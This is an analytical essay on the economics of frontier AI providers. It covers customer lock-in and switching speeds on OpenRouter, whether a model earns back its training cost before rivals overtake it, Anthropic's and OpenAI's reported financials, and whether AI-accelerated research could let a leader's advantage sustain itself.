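A developer can change the model's name in a program in seconds, but prompts, the instructions written for one model, may work less well with another. The new model may also make mistakes with tools that the old one used reliably. Developers can find out only by running many past cases through it. An assistant that remembers a person's projects and preferences is also harder to replace, because the new one starts without them.

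Large companies have further reasons to stay. They may have promised to spend a certain amount in return for a discount, and their security and legal staff may need months to approve a new supplier. Many people never compare models. They use the assistant they have heard of, or the one built into their phone or office software.

A provider's own products can also keep customers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with their makers' models, so switching to a rival's model usually means giving up the program, its settings and the habits users have built around it.

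A provider can use data on where its customers' tasks fail to improve its next model, if its contracts allow this, but such usage data don't make it any harder for customers to leave.

Most of these explanations predict the same thing, that customers stay. Telling them apart takes more specific evidence.

| Possible tie | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Testing, prompts and tools | Customers also put off moving to newer models from the same provider |
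| Stored memory | People with a long history leave less often than similar people with a short one |
| Contracts and security approval | Customers leave mostly when contracts come up for renewal |
| Brand and default placement | Use shifts when the default changes, although the models stay the same |
| Usage data | A provider improves faster where it has more customers, at the same research spending |
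| Own products | Users stay in a product while a better model is available elsewhere |

The argument that ties keep customers with a provider doesn't depend on any tie being very strong, because the leading providers overtake one another so often that each only has to hold its customers until its next release. Ties also grow as a capability lead shrinks, since customers write more prompts, store more history and connect more tools every month. Agents could strengthen them further, because people and companies won't give every new supplier access to their files and permission to act for them. On this view, a company with many customers can survive falling behind briefly, however often it happens, and its rivals gain little from their short leads.

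However, agents could also make it easier for customers to switch providers. A good coding agent can rewrite prompts, adapt software and run the tests, tasks that account for much of the cost of switching.

### How quickly developers move

Zhang and colleagues estimate that on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models more easily than most, a third of the adjustment to a new release happens within three weeks, half within five and a half weeks, and two thirds within about two months. Coding applications adjust fastest. A new frontier version typically enters their ten most-used models in the week it goes on sale, and its share there peaks after about three weeks. It peaks after six weeks in role-play applications and after seven in gateways, which pass on requests from other software.

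Many customers have already tried several providers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which uses account-level records licensed from OpenRouter, reports that over a period of up to 28 months, the average account used more than five models and seven in ten accounts bought from at least two providers. In the latest month, the median application sent all its tokens to one model. Most applications therefore use one model at a time and can replace it, so a rival's better release threatens a provider more than it would if each application needed several models for different jobs.

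Customers sometimes prefer a model that costs more and scores lower than a rival. Fradkin observed this in spring 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, including in the coding applications Cline and Roo Code. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 percent on a programming benchmark without extended reasoning, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with coding tools.

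Timing explains part of the puzzle more simply. Fradkin's data end 17 days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers at first had only an experimental version with strict usage limits. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, customers would have made only about a quarter of their eventual adjustment by then. The comparison shows that customers don't all move at once, but not that a tie kept them from moving for long.

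### Customers who stay for months

The most cited evidence for lasting loyalty is a study of OpenRouter usage by Aubakirova and colleagues, which grouped customers by the month they first used a model. Most groups left quickly, but about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using that model in the fifth month.

Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Cinderella Glass Slipper" effect. Customers try each new model on a job that no earlier model could do. When one succeeds, they build their software around it and have little reason to look further. Customers who arrive later can choose among several models that do the job, so they are less likely to stay with one. GPT-4o mini fits this account, since only the customers who started using it in its launch month stayed in large numbers. No group of customers stayed in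 large numbers with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

OpenRouter wrote the study with the investor a16z, so it is worth comparing with the account-level records, which cover more than 18 million first uses of a model. In the twelfth week, 5.4 percent of the accounts that had tried a closed model were still using it, compared with 4.8 percent for open-weight models. These weekly figures aren't directly comparable with the study's monthly ones, because being active in a particular week is a stricter test than being active at some time in a month. Many of the accounts also belong to people who were only experimenting. But the difference between 5 and 40 percent is large enough to suggest that the two loyal groups were exceptions.

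The study also concludes that a model can win such loyal customers only while they see it as a frontier model. Neither of the two models ranked first when its loyal customers arrived, since OpenAI's o3 topped Epoch AI's index throughout May and June 2025. Both were close to the top, so the conclusion may still be right if the frontier includes models near first place. But how well a model suited a particular job seems to have mattered more than its overall rank.

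Customers are more loyal to providers than to single models. Among five large providers, between 6 and 13 percent of new accounts were still using some model from the same provider in the twelfth week. DeepSeek kept the most accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic after that. Of the ten developers with the most revenue, 80 percent were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 35 percent of the ten leading models. (Staying in the top ten is easier for a developer, because there are far fewer developers than models.)

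Customers also spent a growing share of their money with the same few companies, even as they kept replacing their models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the Herfindahl index of spending concentration rose from about 2,000 to 3,400 across developers but barely changed across models.

OpenRouter removes most of the ties in the table above, because one account and one bill cover every provider and no provider is the default. Anthropic kept its customers best even though leaving is especially easy there, which suggests that they stayed mainly because they liked its models.

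Aubakirova and colleagues' figures for programming support the same conclusion. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of spending on programming for most of the period they studied in 2025, although OpenAI led the overall index for most of that year. More than 80 percent of the use of Anthropic's models was for programming and technology. That share is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic may have improved faster in programming because it had so many programmers as customers, as the argument about usage data predicts, or it may equally have chosen to concentrate on programming and won those customers as a result.

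xAI provides a better example of what placement can do. Programming made up more than 80 percent of the use of its models for most of the same period. In late November 2025, role-play, technology and academic work grew sharply. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to xAI giving a model away through popular consumer applications. Placement can evidently bring in new kinds of users within weeks, but free use says little about whether they would stay and pay.

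### Companies and consumers

The evidence for strong ties to a provider is better among companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed provider within a year. If a provider lost 11 percent of its customers every year, about half would remain after six years.

This figure may overstate customers' loyalty because it counts teams, not money. A company that sends all its new work to a rival but keeps its old provider for one small program hasn't "changed provider" in the usual sense. The leading providers have also stayed close in capability, so few teams had a strong reason to leave. We therefore can't infer from the low rate of departure how many customers would stay with a provider that fell behind.

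Companies' slowness to upgrade to the same provider's newer models is more revealing. The a16z survey found it among OpenAI's customers, and although an investor ran that survey, Datadog's records of actual requests show the same pattern for GPT-4o. Moving from GPT-4o to a newer OpenAI model requires no new supplier, contract or security approval, so something else must have kept these companies from upgrading, most likely the work of testing a replacement or the lack of any need for one. If they delayed even this simple move, they would probably wait longer to switch providers.

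Customers' ties to a product look weaker. Codex was gaining on Claude Code in autumn 2026 because it was cheaper, so programmers leave a product they know when the price difference is large enough.

ChatGPT seems to be the best test of whether brand and habit keep customers, because so many people use it without comparing models. The right measure is its share of all AI assistant use during periods when OpenAI's models did not lead. Its number of users is less informative, because that number can rise in a growing market even as ChatGPT's share falls. OpenRouter's data exclude consumer apps, so they can't be used to measure this share.

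Even a perfectly steady share for ChatGPT would be weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI has never been out of first place on Epoch AI's index for more than about three months at a time since March 2023. Even then, it remained close behind. ChatGPT's record can therefore show whether a famous product survives a few weeks or months in second place, but not what would happen to one whose model was half a year behind everyone else's.

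### Weeks behind and months behind

We can use the speed at which customers adjust to estimate how much their ties to a provider protect it. In the earlier example, a provider falls 0.3 units of capability behind, or about three and a half months of progress, which is enough to eventually cut its share from 27 percent to 14 percent. The table shows its share just before it catches up. The first column of shares uses the speed measured on OpenRouter. The second assumes that customers take six months to make half of the adjustment, which is a guess at how slowly large companies might move.

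| Time spent 0.3 units behind | Share at OpenRouter's speed | Share with slow customers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 25% | 26% |
| 3 weeks | 22% | 26% |
| 3 months | 16% | 22% |
| 6 months | 14% | 19% |

A provider that catches up in eight days loses little share, whether its customers switch quickly, like OpenRouter's, or slowly. After three months behind, it has lost most of the share it will eventually lose if its customers switch quickly, but still has four fifths of its original share if they switch slowly. After six months, it has lost more than a quarter of its original share even if they switch slowly.

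These figures favor the provider because they assume that the gap stays the same. A provider that releases nothing for six months falls further behind each week, and as the gap grows, switching becomes worthwhile for more customers. But the figures also assume that every customer eventually switches, and some small customers never will.

Market growth limits the protection further. Suppose a provider with 27 percent of the market keeps all its existing revenue for a year but wins no new business. If the market triples, as OpenAI's revenue has each year, the provider's share falls to 9 percent, which is still much higher than the 2 percent it would have if customers were free to leave. Its revenue in dollars is unchanged, but its rivals' revenue has grown several-fold, and new customers have no prompts, stored memory or contracts tying them to it.

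Ties also make a short lead less valuable. By the same method, a provider on OpenRouter that gets 0.3 units ahead for eight days would raise its share from 27 to 29 percent. If its customers were slow to switch, it would gain less than half a percentage point. As ties strengthen, a provider earns less from being first by a few days or weeks and mainly needs to avoid falling far behind.

On this evidence, a provider that falls weeks behind can keep nearly all its customers. One that falls many months behind loses most of its developer business. It probably keeps much of its existing business with large companies for a year or so, while new work goes to other providers. The estimate for large companies is less certain because none of the surveys follows the customers of a provider that fell that far behind.

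### Meta's two releases

Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the frontier when Meta released it in April 2025, and no group of its users on OpenRouter stayed in large numbers. In the twelfth week, 6.4 percent of Meta's new accounts were still active, compared with 12.8 percent of Anthropic's. Meta's other apps have billions of users, but that didn't help it on OpenRouter, because developers have no reason to care about those users when choosing a model. However, Llama had few ties to its users to begin with, since anyone could download it and most users had no contract with Meta.

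On 12 October 2026 Meta returned to the frontier with a closed model, Muse Wonder. Developers can buy access directly from Meta or use the model in its coding product, Muse Code (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to Muse Code subscribers, so customers who want Meta's best model have to adopt its coding product too.

Meta also trained the model to remember information about a person across conversations and retrieve it when a task requires it. Meta plans to use Muse Wonder in Muse, the assistant it launched in September. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Muse as able to work across apps, draw on personal information and continue tasks in the background. If Muse works well, a person who has used it for a year will lose a lot by leaving.

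Meta can try to keep customers through memory features and its own products. But it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force, so contracts and security approval mostly favour its rivals. Muse Wonder is therefore a useful test of how much a frontier model can achieve without those advantages.

If capability alone is enough to win customers, developers should have adopted Meta's model quickly. At the speed seen on OpenRouter, they would have made about 60 percent of the eventual adjustment by early December. If large companies have strong ties to their existing providers, Meta's sales to them should lag well behind its sales to independent developers. If placement in a provider's own apps matters most, use should grow mainly inside Muse and Meta's other apps. Usage figures for each kind of customer would show which is happening.

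However, a slow start for Muse Wonder would be hard to interpret because the model joined several others at the frontier without moving far ahead of them. Customers who are satisfied with an equally good model have little reason to switch, even if switching is easy. Only slow adoption of a clearly better model could show that customers were staying because of ties to their provider rather than satisfaction with its model.

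Three days later, Meta gave away the weights of a second model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It can run on a powerful desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio.

Reflection and Mistral had just announced the scores of their own open-weight models when Meta released a better one. Neither had published its weights yet, and both lost their chance to lead among Western open-weight models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls Meta's model the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

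Because Meta gives away the weights, it can't use contracts or retirement dates to keep the people who run this model. Companies that don't want to depend on a provider also get another model they can run themselves. To switch to a better model later, they would still have to test it and adapt their software.

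## Does a model earn back its cost before it is overtaken?

OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Meta, have to recover the cost of their models from the customers who use them, many of whom start moving to newer versions within weeks.

Both companies have lost billions of dollars, but Dario Amodei argues that a provider can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. He gave a simplified example in a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on the next one.

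| Year | Spending on the next model | Revenue from the last model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | none | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's losses keep growing because it pays for each model a year before the revenue comes in. If the company spent another $10 billion in 2026 instead of $100 billion, the $20 billion earned by the third model would give it a large profit. Amodei called the example a cartoon and did not say that each of Anthropic's models had been profitable.

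He also left out the cost of serving customers, which affects whether the first model makes money. At a gross margin of 60 percent, $200 million of revenue leaves $120 million, enough to repay the model's $100 million cost. At 30 percent, it leaves only $60 million. If a rival overtakes the model after six months and its sales stop at $100 million, even a 60 percent margin leaves only $60 million.

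Revenue must also keep rising tenfold when spending does. If the $10 billion model brought in $12 billion in revenue instead of $20 billion, a company with a 60 percent margin would fall $2.8 billion short of recovering the model's cost.

Even if every model is profitable, the company makes money in a given year only when gross profit from its current model exceeds spending on the next. In Amodei's example, at a 60 percent margin, each dollar spent on training returns $1.20 in gross profit, so the company can spend at most 20 percent more on each model than on the last without losing money. Korinek and Vipra estimate that training costs grow 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a model would have to return $3.10 for every dollar of training for the company to break even.

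Amodei treats spending on the successor as an investment that will pay off later, but much of it is a cost of staying in business. A provider that stopped releasing models could lose most of its developer customers within a year, so it can't cut that spending and keep relying on income from its last model.

### What OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its flagship

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study Epoch AI published with the newsletter Exponential View, tests the argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't report revenue or costs for each model, so the study counts everything the company sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models such as GPT-4o.

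OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth, OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship.

To estimate the cost of running the models, Sevilla and colleagues started from a report that OpenAI's gross margin on computing was 33 percent in 2025. That implies OpenAI spent $8.8 billion of its $13.1 billion revenue on computing for customers. OpenAI earned 47 percent of the year's revenue during GPT-5's four months, so they assigned GPT-5 47 percent of the cost and added $0.2 billion for other equipment.

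| GPT-5's four months | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Running the models | −4.3 |
| Staff not working on research | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| Result before research | −0.1 |

OpenAI therefore made a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of 30 percent, and roughly broke even before paying for any research. (It also owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue under a separate agreement, which the table leaves out.)

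On 6 March Sevilla and colleagues revised their January study. They raised their estimate of the cost of running the models, which lowered the gross margin. They also removed the computing used by free users from sales and marketing, so it is now counted only in the cost of running the models. Summaries written before the revision probably give a higher gross margin.

They estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months between the release of o3 in April and that of GPT-5. The $2 billion of gross profit covered only two fifths of that $5 billion. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as the flagship to cover the full amount. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within about three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

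Nobody can say exactly how much of the research was for GPT-5. The $5 billion includes work on other products and later models but leaves out the earlier work on o1 and o3, so it could be too high or too low. The end date is also debatable. Sevilla and colleagues counted GPT-5.2 as a new model because it had more recent training data and reportedly a new architecture. If it was a continuation of GPT-5, GPT-5 would have needed about six more months to earn the missing $3 billion, at December's revenue and the same margin.

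Free users also reduce the margin. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying customers and nearly as much serving free users. If free use counts as advertising, OpenAI's gross margin on its paying customers was about 66 percent. Even then, GPT-5's four months would have brought in about $4 billion, less than the $5 billion spent on research. OpenAI has begun showing adverts to some ChatGPT users, which Sevilla and colleagues think could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

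### Does research for one model pay off in the next?

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. An unprofitable model can still attract customers and investors, and much of the research behind GPT-5 probably helped OpenAI build its successors. Counting all of that research as a cost of GPT-5 makes the model look like a worse investment than it was.

As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-5 itself was worth nothing after four months, but part of the $5 billion went into methods and data that OpenAI could use again. A provider's lead fades much more slowly than a version's revenue share. If the reusable part lost value at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate for a provider's lead, it would lose about 18 percent in four months. GPT-5's gross profit would then have covered its costs if nearly three quarters of the research was reusable. The proportion would have to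 be higher still because GPT-5 also used earlier research, and some of that cost should be counted against it.

No provider discloses how much of its research is reusable, so Zhang and colleagues tried different proportions for OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested whether each company's 2025 revenue, minus the cost of running its models, covered the value that its models and reusable research lost that year. This amount fell short for both companies at every proportion, unless the cost of OpenAI's free users was left out. However, the calculation assumed that reusable research loses 48 to 63 percent of its value a year, somewhat faster than their own estimate of 40 to 50 percent. With the slower rates that national statisticians use for software, both companies would have had a surplus.

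Sevilla and colleagues also note that investors often accept years of losses from a fast-growing company. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023. But Uber didn't have to replace its main product every few months at a rapidly rising cost, so its history is only limited reassurance for an AI provider.

### How much must a version earn in its first month?

Zhang and colleagues use their measured decline to calculate how quickly a version must start earning. Let *R* be its annualized revenue four weeks after launch, meaning that week's revenue multiplied by 52. Let *C* be its development cost, *m* its gross margin and *M* its lifetime revenue as a multiple of *R*. The version repays its cost if

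**m × M × R ≥ C**

*M* depends on how fast the version loses its share and how fast the market grows:

**M = (1/52) × Σ ρ(a) × e^((g − r)(a − 4)/52)**

Here *a* is the version's age in weeks, and ρ(*a*) is its revenue share at that age divided by its share in week 4. The market grows by *g* log points a year, and *r* is a 10 percent interest rate used to discount later revenue. The formula adds up the version's weekly revenue over its life and expresses the total in years of revenue at the week-4 rate.

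| Yearly growth of the market | *M* | *R* needed at a 60% margin | *R* needed at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4.2 × cost | 8.3 × cost |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | 3.1 × cost | 6.3 × cost |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | 2.6 × cost | 5.1 × cost |
| Twelvefold | 1.20 | 1.4 × cost | 2.8 × cost |

In the second row, a version with annualized revenue of $1 billion at week 4 brings in $530 million over its life. At a 60 percent margin, that leaves $318 million to cover what the version cost. To break even, a version therefore needs annualized revenue at week 4 of about 3.1 times its cost.

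OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth rates were close to those in the middle two rows. One month after launch, a version that cost $500 million would need annualized revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, or about $25 million to $30 million a week, to earn back its cost at a 60 percent margin. The revenue needed may be higher, because when Zhang and colleagues divided each provider's reported revenue among its versions according to their shares on OpenRouter, the median version's *M* was 0.41, about the same as in a market that doesn't grow.

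They put the cost of a frontier training run at $100 million to $1 billion, so the required annualized revenue is roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion. In mid-2025, $3 billion was nearly a third of OpenAI's total revenue. It was much easier to reach by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion and $3 billion a year was less than 5 percent of its annualized revenue.

But a training run is only part of the cost. If GPT-5 had to repay all $5 billion of research spending at a 30 percent margin, then a month after launch it would have needed annualized revenue of about $30 billion. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was between $12 billion and $20 billion in those months. The formula overstates the revenue needed by a company that mostly sells subscriptions, because many subscribers keep paying when a new version replaces the old one.

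Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating each version as a separate investment. A provider can release several versions based on the same initial training, so no single version has to earn back the whole cost as long as they earn it back together.

### Anthropic's first profitable quarter

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later. The table uses figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

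| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | not given | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$567 million |

(Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of this came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the notes, which counts as a loss in the accounts although Anthropic paid out no cash.)

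Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on computing. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the figure at just under 70 cents for the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. The computing costs include training, so they cover developing Anthropic's next models as well as running its current ones.

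Anthropic's second quarter also compares well with GPT-5's four months. The company's operating costs in the first quarter were about $6.4 billion. Even if it had spent all of that on research, a 56 percent gross margin in the second quarter would have covered it. Anthropic had 52 percent of its revenue left after paying for all its computing, including training, so its margin before training costs must have been higher, almost certainly above 56 percent.

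Growth explains much of this success. Revenue more than doubled in three months, so one quarter's research spending was small relative to the next quarter's income. If revenue had stayed at $4.7 billion, a 60 percent margin would have left $2.8 billion, which might not have covered the previous quarter's research. A provider that passes this test while growing quickly can therefore fail it once growth slows, even if its margin stays the same.

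Some sceptics expected the profit to be temporary. In May, Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* argued that it depended on two months in which Anthropic paid a reduced rate for computing, and that Anthropic's costs otherwise rose in line with its revenue. The reduced rate would help explain a single good quarter, but the claim about costs is hard to reconcile with the longer record. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, according to Quartz (2026), compared with about $2.50 in early 2025.

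Anthropic had also warned investors that spending on data centres could bring back losses in later quarters, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and losses did return the next quarter.

### Why did the profit disappear?

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two costs, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo. It spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

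The $5 billion is the full price of the short-term computing, and Anthropic would have had to pay for most of that capacity anyway. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity at two thirds of the price, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion, which would also have been enough to turn the loss into a profit. The shortage of computing capacity raises providers' costs, even if it helps them keep their prices up.

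Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, compares the two quarters more fairly by leaving out donations and payments to employees in shares. On this measure, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, while its profit in dollars rose slightly. The decline in profitability was therefore much smaller than the swing from a profit to a loss suggests, though shares given to employees are still a cost to the other shareholders.

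Price competition had only a small effect. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4 percent of third-quarter revenue. The $600 million doesn't include Fable's price cut in November.

### What does the 85 percent margin measure?

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo in The Information, cites a much higher margin in its title. An 85 percent margin means that the costs it includes take 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Computing alone took far more than that in 2026, at 71 cents in the first quarter and 48 cents in the second. In the third quarter, the short-term contracts alone took 29 cents.

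The 85 percent is therefore most likely the share of revenue Anthropic has left after the direct cost of answering paying customers' requests, before training costs. It can't be what remains after all computing costs. Margins that include more costs are much lower.

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Anthropic's margin, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All computing, including training | 52% |
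| All operating costs except share payments and donations | 19% |
| All operating costs | 8% |

Futurum Group reports that Anthropic told investors to expect its gross margin to rise from roughly 50 percent to 77 percent by 2028. If the 85 percent figure were the same kind of margin, Anthropic would have beaten its 2028 target two years early. It is more likely that the 85 percent figure counts fewer costs.

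A margin that excludes training costs can still be used to calculate whether a version repays its development cost, because the payback formula counts training separately. At an 85 percent margin, a version's annualized revenue a month after launch would need to be 1.8 to 2.2 times its development cost, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 times at a 60 percent margin.

If the 85 percent applied to all of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, serving customers cost about $1.7 billion. The other $3.9 billion of computing would have gone mostly to training and research. This would support Amodei's account that profits from the current model pay for an expensive successor, but it would also mean that Anthropic keeps little of that profit as long as it has to build the successor.

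### OpenAI's losses in 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The operating loss was $20.92 billion and the net loss $60.4 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

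The accounts fit the GPT-5 study fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues found that OpenAI's costs before research were about equal to its revenue. If that was true of the whole year, those costs were about $13 billion. Adding $15 billion for research and $2.6 billion for Microsoft's share of revenue gives about $31 billion. The audited total is $3 billion higher, so the study did not overstate OpenAI's overall costs, although some of the difference may be unrelated to models.

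Comparing these losses with Anthropic's 2026 results would be unfair because they cover different years. In 2025, Anthropic too spent more on computing than it earned. OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and programmers.

OpenAI's accounts are nevertheless strong evidence that a capability lead doesn't automatically pay for itself. OpenAI had the top-scoring model on Epoch AI's index on all but 39 days of 2025, but spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned.

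### Would Anthropic's profit survive slower growth?

Anthropic's second quarter shows that a frontier provider can pay for its current models and its next ones at the same time. It is weak evidence that the profit will last, because revenue was more than doubling every three months and Anthropic was never far behind its rivals. Several profitable quarters with slow growth would be much stronger evidence, and so would a profit while a rival was several months ahead.

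The third quarter was a mild test of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's Fable 5 was first on Epoch AI's index for most of that quarter, but it accounted for only a small part of what businesses spent with Anthropic. If Mowshowitz is right, the quality of the models customers use every day mattered more to Anthropic's income than having the top-ranked one.

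The quarter may also have been slower because demand is lower in the summer or because, as Williams suggests, Claude Code and Anthropic's other products are running out of new customers. One quarter isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The cause matters because a better model could fix a problem with quality but would do less in a market that is nearly full.

Anthropic's income depends on newer models almost as heavily as the OpenRouter data suggests. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. Some of this shift to newer models is automatic, because subscribers get a new model when Anthropic changes the default.

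By September, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. But Lorica notes that many large customers can reduce their spending without waiting for a long contract to end, so this growth doesn't mean they are tied to Anthropic.

Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can't reduce its own commitments so easily. By November it had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully examined seven large contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion. Spread evenly over two decades, the $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of $68 billion. The payments probably won't be even, though, and Williams thinks annual revenue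 must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them.

Long contracts are also Anthropic's remedy for the third-quarter loss, because they replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper capacity. They make the company more profitable if demand keeps growing, but they also make it harder to cut costs if demand stops growing. If Anthropic fell behind and lost a fifth of its third-quarter revenue while its costs stayed the same, its operating loss would grow from about $0.6 billion to $4 billion a quarter.

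Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover a loss of $4 billion a quarter for about nine years. A provider with that much money can survive one or two weak models, as long as its commitments don't rise much faster than its revenue.

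## Could a lead begin to sustain itself?

So far, a provider's capability lead has halved in 12 to 17 months. People did most of the research in that period, but models now write much of the code at leading labs and run many of the experiments. A provider with the best model could use it to build an even better one before rivals catch up. Sales of that model would pay for more chips, and while chips are scarce, rivals can't use the ones the leader rents. The provider could also use each new model itself for months before selling it, and competitors couldn't buy or copy the model during that time.

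If this goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Progress would then depend mostly on how much computing power a company has. Followers have caught up partly by hiring the leaders' researchers and reading published work, but neither would help much if the new ideas came from a model the leader kept to itself.

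### When does a lead grow?

A lead grows only if being ahead speeds up the leader's research by more than imitation speeds up its followers' progress. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each company's own research produces 12 months of progress a year, measured at today's pace. Suppose followers also close half the gap each year by imitation, including distillation. In the first year that gives them three extra months, or 15 in total.

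| Research speed-up from the leader's better model | Leader's progress in year one | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 months | 4.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 25% | 15 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |

(The last column assumes that the speed-up rises and falls with the size of the lead.)

The break-even point in the real market may be similar. If leads fade as fast as Zhang and colleagues find, a provider six months ahead would need to do research a quarter to a third faster than its rivals to stay six months ahead. This speedup would have to be in addition to any help leaders already got from their own models, because the measured rate includes that help.

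If AI makes everyone's research 50 percent faster, the leader and its followers each make six extra months of progress a year. Imitation still cuts the lead from six months of progress to three, which followers can cover in two calendar months at the new pace.

Faster progress could still make a lead more valuable. Suppose followers always stay four months behind. The demand estimates described earlier imply that the leader's model then has about two and a half times the appeal of an otherwise identical rival's. If the pace of progress doubles, the same four months create a much larger gap between the models, and the ratio rises to about six. But old versions would also lose value even faster, keeping about 0.4 percent of their revenue share after a year instead of 6 percent.

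### How much faster is research at the leading labs?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

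Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than good work, and that the fourfold estimate is probably somewhat too high too. METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the program was initially, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

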